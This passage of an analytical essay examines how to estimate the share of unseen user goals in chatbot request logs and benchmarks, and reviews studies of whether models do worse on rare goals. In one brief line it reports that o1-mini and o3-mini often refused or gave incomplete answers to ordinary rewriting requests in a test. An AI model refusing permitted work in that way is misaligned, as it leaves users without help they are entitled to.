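so the index is the proportion of the log's distinct goals that are singletons. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that this ratio converges to α for power laws and a wider family of similar distributions. The unseen share is about αD/n, so it falls as n^(α−1).

The made-up log has 250 singletons among 400 goals, which gives α = 0.625. If the power law holds beyond the end of the log, further requests should give:

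| Requests | Distinct goals | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1,700 | 10.5% |
| 73,000 | 5,800 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 1.9% |
| 5,300,000 | 85,000 | 1% |

Halving the unseen share always takes more than six times as many requests. The number of prompts to write also rises steeply. A builder who wants a prompt for every goal in the log needs about 5,400 more prompts to go from 25% unseen to 5%, and then about 79,000 more to reach 1%, which would cover another 4% of traffic.

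### A total that moves away

Chao1 gave a lower bound of 921 on the total number of user goals, seen and unseen. Under the power law, the log would contain more than 921 distinct goals after about 3,800 requests. This is consistent with Chao1's lower bound.

The bound also rises as the log grows. Under a power law, f2 is about (1 − α)/2 times f1. Putting this into the Chao1 formula gives an estimated total of

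D/(1 − α)

With α = 0.625, the Chao1 estimate would always imply that the log contains at most 37.5% of all goals, whether the log held 1,000 requests or a million. The estimated total would grow in proportion to the number of goals found, so a builder who treated it as a target would never get any closer to it by collecting more requests. At a million requests, the log would contain 30,000 goals and the estimated total would be 80,000.

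We can see the start of this in the made-up log without assuming a power law. A random half of the log has, on average, about 255 goals, 174 singletons and 40 doubletons, which gives a Chao1 total of roughly 640, compared with 921 for the full log. If the estimate were close to the true total, doubling the log would hardly have changed it.

Short forecasts are much less sensitive to the shape of the tail. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a formula for how many new goals would appear if the log doubled in size:

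new goals = f1(2^α − 1)/α

For the log, this is 217. The Good-Toulmin series gave 192, with a typical error of 24, and Chao and colleagues' extension of the rarefaction curve gave 199. At 100,000 requests, the power law predicts about 7,100 distinct goals, while the extended curve never exceeds 921.

### How much depends on the index

The figures of 73,000 and 5.3 million requests look more precise than they are, because a small change in α makes a large difference over a long extrapolation. Starting from 25% unseen at 1,000 requests:

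| α | Requests needed for 5% unseen | Requests needed for 1% unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 625,000 |
| 0.625 | 73,000 | 5.3 million |
| 0.75 | 625,000 | 391 million |

The log is consistent with more than one value of α. With α = 0.625, it should have about 47 doubletons, but it has 60. The ratio of doubletons to singletons gives α = 0.52, which would reduce the 73,000 requests to about 29,000.

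Another check is to plot the rarefaction curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where a power law is a straight line with slope α. The request log's curve bends, with a slope of about 0.78 between 100 and 250 requests and 0.65 between 500 and 1,000. If the slope keeps falling, the power law overestimates both the number of goals still to come and the work needed to reach 5%. Anyone who extrapolates with a power law should publish the plot and the results for several values of α.

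False singletons raise both α and the estimated unseen share. If 50 of the log's singletons (one in twenty of all requests) really belong to common goals, correcting their labels leaves 200 singletons among 350 goals and lowers α to 0.57. The unseen share then starts at 20% instead of 25%, and is projected to reach 5% after about 25,000 requests instead of 73,000.

The Arena figures would require an extreme index. If Arena's log grew from 10,000 prompts to 350,000 while novelty fell from 80% to 70%, α would be 0.96. With α = 0.625, novelty would have dropped to 21%. At α = 0.96, halving the unseen share would take over 30 million times as many prompts. It seems more plausible that people's requests were changing, or that the cut-off classed many versions of the same goal as new, than that the tail is so heavy.

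### Why heavy tails help Good-Turing

Heavy tails improve the estimate of the unseen share, even though they do so much damage to estimates of the total. As a log grows, Good-Turing's error becomes small relative to the unseen share if the tail follows a power law, but not if the tail is geometric.

Good-Turing relies on singletons, and a heavy tail provides plenty of them. Under a power law, the number of singletons grows as n^α. The chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the relative error shrinks as n^(−α/2). The relative error is about 7% for the made-up log and would be about 0.8% at a million requests. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* adds that Good-Turing achieves this rate, the best possible for power laws in general, without requiring a value for α.

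With a geometric distribution, the expected number of singletons stays about the same as the log grows. Suppose each goal has half the share of the one before. At 1,000 requests, the common goals have all appeared many times, and only the few goals with shares near one in 1,000 have a realistic chance of appearing exactly once. At a million requests, the same is true of goals with shares near one in a million. The expected number of singletons is about 1.4 in both cases, and roughly one log in five has none. For those logs, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is exactly zero, which is certainly wrong because there are always rarer goals that have not appeared.

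In that situation, the unseen share is only about 0.14% for 1,000 requests, so an error of 100% hardly matters to a developer checking whether an average score is reliable. It matters more to someone estimating how often an extremely rare but dangerous request will arrive.

Good-Turing can work even when the tail doesn't follow a power law exactly. Ben-Hamou and colleagues extend the result to some distributions with tails lighter than a power law but heavier than geometric. It may therefore still work for a log like the made-up one, whose curve bends.

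### Two services with the same log

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no formula can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. A formula that handled geometric tails would therefore still fail on some other distribution. For the proof, they construct two distributions that can produce exactly the same sample but have different unseen shares.

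They start with shares that halve at each step, and then divide most of these shares between two goals, with a quarter going to one and three quarters to the other. Take one such pair, X and Y, that together account for 0.1% of requests. All the rarer goals together account for another 0.1%, because the terms after any point in a halving sequence add up to the term at that point. Now imagine two services that differ only in which goal of the pair is more common:

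| | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of all rarer goals | Unseen share if the log has X but not Y or anything rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.025% | 0.075% | 0.1% | 0.175% |
| Service B | 0.075% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.125% |

Suppose a log of 3,250 requests contains every goal more common than this pair, and also X, but not Y or anything rarer. Either service could have produced this exact log. An estimator uses only the log, so it must give the same answer for both services, even though A's unseen share is 1.4 times B's. The best compromise is about 0.146%, which is still off by a sixth of the true share for each service.

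The number of times X appears is only a weak clue. X would appear about 0.8 times on average in a log from service A and 2.4 times in one from service B, and a goal with either average could easily appear once or twice.

A larger log would settle which of X and Y is more common, so one ambiguous log doesn't prove the theorem. But as the log grows, the same problem arises with a rarer pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that each time the log doubles, there is a new pair at the critical level of rarity, and the chance of an ambiguous log stays above a fixed minimum. For any estimator, they go through the pairs in order and give each one whichever arrangement the estimator handles worse. This produces a single distribution on which that estimator's relative error does not converge to zero.

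The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. The minimum chance in the proof is only two in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian say they didn't try to find the best constants. The bad distribution is also tailored to one estimator, and we have no reason to think users' goals come in such pairs. Mossel and Ohannessian also show that we can solve the problem for light tails if we know the form of the distribution in advance. For example, if we knew that each goal's share was a fixed fraction of the previous one's, we could estimate that fraction from the common goals and calculate the rest.

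*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. It treats the distribution as random, using a standard model, the Dirichlet process, in which shares fall off roughly geometrically. In this model, once we know the size of the log, we can learn nothing more about the unseen share from its contents. The range of plausible values shrinks as the log grows, but the unseen share shrinks at the same rate, so the relative uncertainty stays the same.

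A heavy tail has many goals at every level of rarity. Some pairs will be arranged like service A's and others like service B's, and when a log contains hundreds of singletons, these differences mostly average out. With a geometric tail, the estimate depends on only one or two goals, which are too few for the differences to average out.

A builder can check whether the tail is heavy or geometric by counting the singletons in random subsamples of increasing size. In the made-up log, the number rises from about 174 in 500 requests to 250 in 1,000. If the labels are right, this growth is typical of a heavy tail. With a geometric tail, the number would stay at one or two, and the builder could stop worrying about coverage long before the estimate became a problem.

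## Chat logs and benchmarks as samples

All the estimates so far assume that a log is a random sample of the requests that matter, but people disagree about which requests those are. A company testing its own chatbot cares about the requests that chatbot receives. Researchers who publish a general benchmark usually want to describe requests to all models. Someone asking what models should be able to do may care about latent demand, meaning the goals people would bring to a model if they expected it to succeed.

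The Good-Turing estimate and related estimates describe only the traffic the log came from. If the made-up log of 1,000 requests came from a homework helper, then 25% is the unseen share for that homework helper while the log was running. We can't use the singletons to learn about people who use a different service or requests that nobody has bothered to type.

Traffic differs a lot from one service to another. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic without showing analysts the text. On Claude.ai, over 10% of conversations were about developing web and mobile apps. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models can and will do. If a benchmark builder used one of these as a sample of all AI use, the mix of goals would depend on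 which one they chose.

### Repeats and templates

Even for a single service, requests aren't independent draws. Arena found that many of its duplicate prompts came from one person on one day, because visitors put a question to two models, vote, and then try it on another two. Removing these repeats raised the share of prompts unlike any earlier prompt from 65% to 80%. (Arena also gives 65% as the share of prompts seen before, but only the other reading fits. If 60% of the remaining 35% are repeats by the same user, removing them leaves 65 new prompts out of 79, or 82%.)

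The Good-Turing estimate is too low when users repeat their own requests, because a held-out request may match another from the same user in the log, while a new user has no earlier requests there to match.

We can correct for this by holding out users instead of requests. Suppose that 40 of the made-up log's 60 doubletons each came from one person asking twice, and that every other repeated goal came from at least two people. If we hold out each user in turn, the 250 singletons and the 80 requests in those 40 doubletons look new, so the estimated unseen share for a new user's requests is 330/1,000, or 33%. Repeats also make the standard error too small, so we should compute the interval by resampling whole users.

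Users are hard to tell apart in public logs. Hicke and Tomlinson treated each scrambled IP address in WildChat-4.8M as a user, after excluding 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. The excluded addresses were only 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the total.

Some of the traffic probably comes from programs. Late in the WildChat-4.8M data, Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in conversations and addresses, caused by prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026), a study of how to route requests between servers, measured how much prompts reuse the opening text of earlier ones. In WildChat-4.8M, reuse between users was 28% and reuse by the same user about 5%. In a dataset modelled on production traffic, the figures were 0.3% and 89%.

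Two prompts with the same opening can have different goals, so these rates don't measure how often goals repeat. But the 28% suggests that holding out one address at a time may not be enough, since a single program can use many addresses.

Adding 1,000 templated prompts with a few common goals to the made-up log would double n but leave f1 at 250, so the estimate would fall to 12.5%. That estimate would be correct for the total traffic but much too low for the requests people type themselves.

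Popular test questions, such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, also lower the estimate while people keep asking them. The effect is usually small. If test questions were 5% of the hypothetical log and none were singletons, the estimated unseen share among the other requests would be 250/950, or 26%, rather than 25%.

### Who is in the log

People choose which service to use, and different services attract different people. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model classify the purpose of conversations in WildChat and with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The shares at the start and end of each study period were:

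| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | 62% → 49% | 32% → 17% |
| Research a question | 13% → 19% | 23% → 11% |
| Generate text | 6% → 12% | 23% → 55% |
| Find a website | 5% → 2% | almost none |

WildChat users were most like Copilot's most active users. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. WildBench comes from the same project, so it may also be a poor guide to what a typical Copilot user wants.

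Self-selection can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose 80% of the requests we care about come from people like those in the made-up log, and the unseen share for those people is 25%. The overall unseen share is then 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, plus a fifth of the unseen share among everyone else. It could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and we can't narrow that range using the log. If the other people have different jobs or speak different languages, I'd expect the overall share to be above 25%.

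Anthropic reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of its survey respondents, similar to their share of Claude usage, but only 4% of US employment. Tamkin and colleagues found that explanations of economic theories and questions about care for the elderly were more common in non-English conversations. WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto kept only English prompts, which probably removed some user goals.

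### Change over time

User requests also vary with the date and time. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of Anthropic's report used seven-day samples, which include a weekend but can easily miss tax season.

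Changes in what users ask for usually make the estimate too low, because new kinds of request had no chance of getting into the log. A builder can check for this by holding out the most recent week of requests and comparing it with a random held-out set. Suppose 25% of the random set looks new but 32% of the last week does, with the same number of requests left in the log each time. If the builder has already removed repeats by the same user, the extra seven percentage points are probably due to change over time.

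Much of the change comes from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did over the same period. Anthropic reports that Claude's early adopters were highly technical, while its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

The biggest recent change is the move from chat to the long agentic tasks that Anthropic described in June 2026. When people produce a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In the coding tool Claude Code, the median session that produces a post or article has a single human prompt.

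When users hand over whole projects, the unit of counting changes as well as the mix of requests. Thirteen small requests for an outline, a better opening and a shorter ending can become one request for a finished article. The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M had little reason to do so in 2023, so the dataset's singletons are poor evidence of how many such projects people now have in mind.

### Requests people have stopped making

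Latent demand is harder to estimate because people decide what to ask partly based on what has worked before. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to make a text more formal but shorter, gets a longer text, and never tries again. That goal is missing from later logs because the model was bad at it, and collecting more requests from the same users won't reveal it.

There is fairly good evidence that early experience shapes how people phrase requests. Zhu and colleagues followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 sessions. Text patterns that users tried early were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again, perhaps because they expected the new model to behave differently. However, the data can't establish cause and effect and mainly concern wording.

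Hicke and Tomlinson's data bear more directly on the question of goals. Individual Copilot users changed little over six months, but shifted somewhat from exploring new uses to repeating familiar ones. From the start, people who became heavy users had more complex and professional tasks and more completed conversations than others.

One possible explanation is that people whose goals the model handles badly leave early, so most of the logged requests come from people it suits. The study doesn't test this, and its measure of completion is weak. Two human annotators agreed only 62% of the time on whether the model had completed the user's task.

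Surveys may reveal some of what is missing from chat logs. Anthropic linked the usage of about 9,700 Claude users to their survey answers, and found that people think AI could do a larger share of their work than Claude usage in their occupation shows. But some of this gap exists because nobody does every task in their occupation and because the survey mostly reached frequent users. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which would leave out people who tried Claude once and gave up.

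### Deduplicated and suppressed data

Published datasets often lack the counts that the Good-Turing estimate requires, because someone has removed either the repeats or the rare goals. Either kind of processing can turn the made-up log's 25% into an absurd figure:

| Version of the log | Goals | Requests | f1 | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| One request kept per goal | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
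| Goals with fewer than five requests removed | 42 | 468 | 0 | 0% |

Benchmark builders remove repeats because grading the same request twice wastes money. WildBench did this, so when its tasks are sorted into narrow categories, nearly every task is the only one in its category. The estimated share of unseen goals is then close to 100%, regardless of what users want.

Arena-Hard-Auto can produce two absurd estimates, depending on what counts as a goal. It has two prompts from each of 250 topics. If every prompt counts as a separate goal, there are 500 singletons and the estimate is 100%. If every topic counts as a goal, there are 250 doubletons and no singletons, so the estimate is 0%, even though the builders left out most of the topics they had found. Both results come from the benchmark's design, so neither is evidence about its users.

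Companies remove rare groups to protect privacy. Anthropic says Clio's minimum cluster size keeps it from exposing topics that might be specific to individuals. Tamkin and colleagues write that a cluster must exceed a minimum number of both accounts and conversations, but they don't publish either number. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that is too small. A minimum of 50 chats would remove every goal in the made-up log, where the most common goals appear 29 times.

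For the Economic Index, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) specifies a minimum of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region within a country, but no minimum per task. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The testers couldn't identify any users, but Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies.

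Clio would produce few singletons even without a minimum. Its clustering method, k-means, puts every conversation into one of a fixed number of clusters, so an unusual request joins the nearest one. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 of these assignments by hand, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. Some of those conversations may have had rare goals. The team also warns that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

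The number of suppressed requests still puts an upper limit on f1/n. Suppose the publisher of the made-up log reveals only that it removed 532 requests with rare goals. Every singleton must be among them, so f1/n can be at most 53%. Anthropic's public data has a similar total, labelled "not_classified", which combines conversations filtered for privacy with those that Clio couldn't classify. That total limits the number of singleton clusters, but not the number of rare goals inside larger clusters.

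A company could solve much of this problem by publishing f1, f2 and the other counts without describing the groups. Knowing that 250 groups contained one conversation each wouldn't reveal what anyone had talked about.

### Counting matches in a fresh log

Anyone with access to recent requests can estimate the unseen share more simply and directly. They can draw a random sample from the traffic they care about, compare each request with the goals in the benchmark, and calculate the proportion that match none of them. This works for a deduplicated benchmark, and even for one whose goals were invented.

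Suppose reviewers check 400 fresh requests and 132 match nothing in the benchmark. The estimated unseen share is 132/400, or 33%. For a proportion p among m independent requests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/m)

which here is √(0.33 × 0.67/400), or 2.35 percentage points. The 95% binomial interval is therefore about 28.4% to 37.6%. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 2,100 requests.

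This formula fails if every request has a match, because the interval shrinks to zero. The reviewers can then use 3/m as an approximate 95% upper limit, which is 0.75% for 400 requests.

Repeats matter much less than before. A random sample of 400 requests from a busy service will rarely include two from the same person, and a request that matches the benchmark counts as a match no matter how many other people have made it.

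Matching errors do matter. Suppose the reviewers overlook 10% of true matches and wrongly accept 5% of requests that have no match. If the true unseen share is u, the share they report as unmatched will be

0.95u + 0.10(1 − u)

Setting this equal to 33% gives u = 27%, with an interval of 21.6% to 32.5%. Rechecking some of the 400 requests more carefully would provide estimates of the two error rates, although uncertainty about those rates would widen the interval.

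Arena did a version of this comparison to look for contamination and found that under 1% of its users' prompts appeared in popular benchmarks. By this measure, over 99% of requests were unseen, but the measure is much stricter than checking whether a benchmark tests the same kind of goal, because it counts only benchmark prompts that are close to the user's own.

Outsiders might be able to do this with private data too. In a pilot that began in February 2026, three research groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic gave the groups totals and cluster descriptions but no transcripts. A benchmark builder could ask which goal on a list each conversation matches.

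The list would need a "none of these" option, because Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise choose an answer even when the conversation doesn't support one. With 250,000 independent conversations, the margin of error from sampling would be under 0.2 percentage points, so nearly all the remaining error would come from wrong matches.

### Finding goals that logs omit

A fresh log still contains only what people choose to type. To include latent demand, a builder has to find goals somewhere else.

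Chang and colleagues sampled a constructed goal-space. This method includes combinations that people rarely request, but also some that perhaps nobody wants, and it misses any goal outside the space.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, take goals from a model's own outputs. They generate an image or a piece of text, show it to a person, and ask that person to prompt the same model until it produces something as close as possible. The method comes from splitting a user's disappointment into two parts:

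best possible result − result achieved = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result achieved)

They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. The model has already produced the target, so the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall comes from the difficulty of steering the model.

Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts made with ten image generators. The text experiment used five language models from 2024 or earlier. People had to prompt a model to turn a news headline into a target version in a different style, and they could use words from the target version only if the original headline also contained them. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and a person's last attempt wasn't reliably closer to the target version than their first.

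This shows that people can fail to get something the model can produce, and some may stop asking for it. But the method can't find goals that the model can't meet at all. The researchers also chose the captions and headlines that the targets came from, so how often a goal appears in the test doesn't measure how many people want it.

A builder could instead have language models play the part of users. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested this on a customer-service agent at Nubank, a digital bank. They compared 1,000 simulated conversations with 4,000 real ones:

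| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median words per conversation | 19 | 111 |
| Median messages per conversation | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most 50 customer words | 89.0% | 22.4% |

The simulated customers sent twice as many messages but wrote almost six times as many words, so their messages were probably longer. The simulation was still useful for comparing agents. It correctly ranked the best and worst of four versions but swapped the middle two.

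The simulator would be much less useful for counting goals. It inferred what customers might want from a description of the agent and its tools, and real conversations were an optional input. It could easily miss a goal that the agent's designers had also missed, and the number of singletons would depend on its settings. Interviewing people who have stopped using a model might reveal more of these missed goals, though people can't easily list things they've never thought of asking.

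Invented goals shouldn't go into the counts from a log, whatever their source. Adding 100 of them to the made-up log, with one request each, would raise the Good-Turing estimate from 25% to 350/1,100, or 32%, even though nothing about the users had changed. A builder can instead add them to the benchmark and check them against fresh requests. If 20 of the 132 unmatched requests match an invented goal, the benchmark's unseen share falls from 33% to 28%. We can't tell from the fresh log whether the invented goals that match nothing are useless or are things people have given up asking for.

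## Whether models do worse on rare goals

Premise 4 in the argument about misleading scores was that models do worse on rare goals than on common ones. The premise only requires rarity and failure to be correlated. If rare goals happen to be harder, a score based on common goals will be too high, even if rarity itself doesn't cause failures. The cause matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, or to predict how a model will handle goals that aren't in any log.

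Researchers have studied several different things that could count as rarity:

| A goal can be... | Example |
|---|---|
| rare among requests | "Write a limerick about my stapler" |
| rare in training data | "Explain the by-laws of this tiny village" |
| an unusual combination of common parts | "Make this more formal but shorter" |
| hard | "Find the bug in this enormous program" |

A goal's rarity often doesn't match its difficulty. Few people want a limerick about a stapler, but any recent model can write one. Debugging is one of the most common uses of chatbots, and some of it is very hard. A direct test of premise 4 would count how often each goal appears in a log, then compare graded answers for common and rare goals. Most available studies instead test something that usually accompanies rarity.

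### Unusual combinations

Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on unusual combinations. They measure steering error, the straight-line distance in goal-space between the text the user wanted and the text the model wrote.

Suppose a text scores 0.5 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants it harder to read (0.8) but no more formal. The model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is

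√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

We can split this error into two parts. The first, miscalibration, is how far the model overshot or undershot in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The second, side effects (which the paper calls orthogonality), is the movement in directions the user didn't ask for, divided by the total movement. Here it is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.71.

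The team ran its main test of 2,048 requests on four GPT models (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), five Llama 3 models, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and three Qwen3 models. It put the results for o1-mini and o3-mini in an appendix because both models often refused or gave incomplete answers.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 had 0.429. Choosing positions in the space at random would give 0.770. An error of 0.452 entirely in length would make the text about 650 words too long or too short. Side effects were the main problem, with a median of 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger and newer models got closer to the requested size of change, but their side effects were hardly any smaller.

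In ordinary writing, texts that are harder to read also tend to be more formal. About half of the requests changed both reading difficulty and formality, so the team could compare requests that fit this correlation with requests that went against it. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 on requests that fit it (for example, "harder to read and more formal") and 0.535, about a third higher, on requests that went against it ("harder to read and less formal"). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

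This is good evidence that those models did worse on one kind of unusual combination, but weaker evidence about rare requests, because Chang and colleagues didn't measure how often people make them. They collected rewriting requests from chat logs by keyword search, which doesn't show how common each kind is.

The link they tested is between properties of texts, and people's requests may not follow it. Many people want a business email to be more formal but easier to read, which goes against the link. Hardly anyone would want text that is more formal and harder to read, even though that combination follows the link.

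The team's main test used source texts resampled to spread more evenly over the goal-space. When they used the ordinary mix of texts instead, the results were similar, and if anything slightly worse. They take this to mean that steering is slightly harder on the more common goals. However, they drew the requested changes at random in both versions, so the comparison mainly shows that it doesn't matter much whether the source text is typical, and it can't show whether common requests are easier than rare ones.

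### What training changed

Chang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, rewarding the model more for smaller steering errors. On new requests of this kind, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119.

They then tested the model on requests to change both attributes, which it had not seen in this training. The average side effects were:

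| Type of request | Before training | Best of 128 attempts, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the usual link | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Goes against it | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap almost vanished because side effects on the ordinary combinations got worse, while the model hardly improved on the unusual ones.

One explanation is that the original model tended to change difficulty and formality together. A model that always raises both by the same amount has no side effects when the user wants both raised equally, but all of its movement is a side effect when the user wants one raised and the other lowered equally. A real model with a milder version of this tendency scores better on ordinary combinations than its ability to control each attribute separately would justify, and it loses that advantage when training removes the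 tendency.

This suggests that a shortage of examples of the unusual combinations didn't cause the gap, since the extra training contained none. It also counts against the idea that those combinations are inherently harder and so will always have more side effects. But the table covers only side effects, so it doesn't show whether the trained model got closer to the target on both kinds of request. Before training, the model copied the source text for 13% of the one-attribute requests, which counts as having no side effects. If it also copied texts in the two-attribute test, the figures in the first column understate its side effects.

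The habit may not come directly from patterns in ordinary text either. After accounting for the source text and the instruction, Chang and colleagues found that many of the correlations between attributes in the 8B model's rewrites had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. They conclude that the model itself may introduce some of the correlations.

One pair of rewrites shows why opposing changes can be hard for any writer. The request was to make a text more formal and easier to read. The original model replaced short words with long ones, raising the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word, which added about 7 school grades to the reading difficulty. The trained model also used longer words (1.4 syllables on average), which added 3.5 grades, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which removed 3.9. Because formal English tends to have longer words, a writer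 has to compensate elsewhere to make a more formal text easier to read, but not to make it harder.

### Rare facts and rare words

Evidence on training data is older and mostly concerns facts. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), cited in *LongTail-Swap* (2025), found that language models did much worse on questions about rarely mentioned people, places and things. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia review the research since then in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). They still treat the loss of rarely mentioned knowledge as an open problem, and argue that common evaluation methods obscure it.

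The effect is less clear when the model is given the facts. *TailNLG* (2026) tests how well models turn supplied facts into sentences in English, Italian and Spanish. It compares well-known and obscure subjects using perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Perplexity was higher for obscure subjects with some models but lower with the Gemma models. Language had a more consistent effect, with better results in English than in Italian or Spanish. Both are widely written, so the test provides little evidence about languages with few speakers online.

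Many chat requests are more like this test than like a quiz. Someone who types "Make this email shorter" supplies the email, so it hardly matters whether the people named in it appeared in the model's training data.

Rare facts are also a poor proxy for rare goals. If requests for the same operation share a goal, then "Explain photosynthesis" and "Explain the by-laws of this tiny village" have the same goal. A model could fail on the second because it lacks the facts, and the number of singletons in the log would not reflect this. A finer sorting rule would separate the two requests, and failures due to missing knowledge would then count as failures on rare goals. Whether this evidence supports premise 4 therefore depends partly on how we define a goal.

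*LongTail-Swap* tests how well models handle grammar and meaning with rare words, including models trained on small amounts of text. Scores varied much more between model designs on rare words than on common ones. If the same is true of user goals, two models could score about the same on a benchmark of common requests but very differently on other requests.

### Finer instructions

A goal can also be rare because it is very specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, test this with a benchmark called SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and language, with eight targets at each of three levels of detail in each area. For example, the broad target might be to write more redundantly, the middle one to rephrase each point immediately, and the finest one to include the characters "(i.e.,". The paper labels the finest targets as the least frequent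 in natural text, using a rating of high, medium or low rather than a count.

The team compared two ways of steering a model. They either put the target in the prompt, or changed the numbers inside the model as it ran (activation steering). GPT-4.1 mini then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the target, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. Averaging the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B over the three areas gives:

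| Method | Broad target | Middle | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Target in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Activation steering (DiffMean) | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Activation steering (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The top row shows that the model almost never met the finest targets by accident, but when prompted to meet them, it did about as well as on the broad ones. Prompting also still worked fairly well on the finest targets in the other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 3.11 and 2.72.

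So a model can reliably produce something it would almost never write unprompted. Activation steering failed on the same targets, so their rarity can't fully explain the failures. But an instruction to include a particular word is about the simplest a user can give, so we can't infer from these results how the models would handle a specific request that required more judgement, such as writing a complaint in the style of an apologetic Victorian butler.

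The instruction-following benchmark IFBench tests models on output constraints that are deliberately unlike those in older tests. A model that does well on the older constraints but badly on these may have learned the older ones too narrowly, but the new ones may also be harder. Because researchers invented the constraints, IFBench measures how well models follow unfamiliar instructions, not instructions that users rarely give.

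### Work that is missing from public logs

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compare common and uncommon requests more directly in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They searched 4.5 million public conversations, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for 2,087 work activities listed in O*NET. They found at least 50 suitable requests for 143 of them. For the rest, they had a language model play the part of workers and write requests.

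The team then picked 20 activities at random from the 143 and 20 from the others, wrote synthetic requests for both groups, and compared ten models. The models' rankings on the two groups had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that was good at the activities found in the logs was usually good at the others too.

This is reassuring for anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between models, but it doesn't contradict premise 4. A language model judged each answer against one from o3-mini. If every model, including o3-mini, did much worse on the activities missing from the logs, the scores could stay the same.

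The two groups also differ less in rarity than they seem to. To save money, the team searched thoroughly for only 200 activities. They estimate that a full search would have found at least 50 requests each for 806 activities instead of 143. Those 806 would include about a third of the activities in the "missing" group, or roughly seven of the 20 they tested. The search missed even the two most common activities in Anthropic's data, improving software and tutoring students.

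How the requests were written may have mattered more than whether the activity was common. For the 20 activities with both real and synthetic requests, the rankings from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.67, which is lower than the correlation between different activities when all requests were synthetic.

There was one hint that common requests can hide differences between models. On 500 random public requests, gpt-oss-120b tied for first. When Wan and colleagues tested each of the 143 activities separately, one model had a statistically clear lead on 37 of the tests, and on 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. But the separate tests used only work requests, so the difference may not be due to rarer goals.

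*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) has nearly all the data needed to test directly whether models do worse on rare goals. It matches WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks, which gives a count for each task, and uses almost 5,000 scenarios to test an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. But the paper compares the agent's success with usage by occupation, not by task, and all nine occupations in the test are common in WildChat. The scenarios cover 130 tasks, so someone could reuse the results to compare the agent's success on tasks that appear often in WildChat with its success on those that appear fewer than four times.

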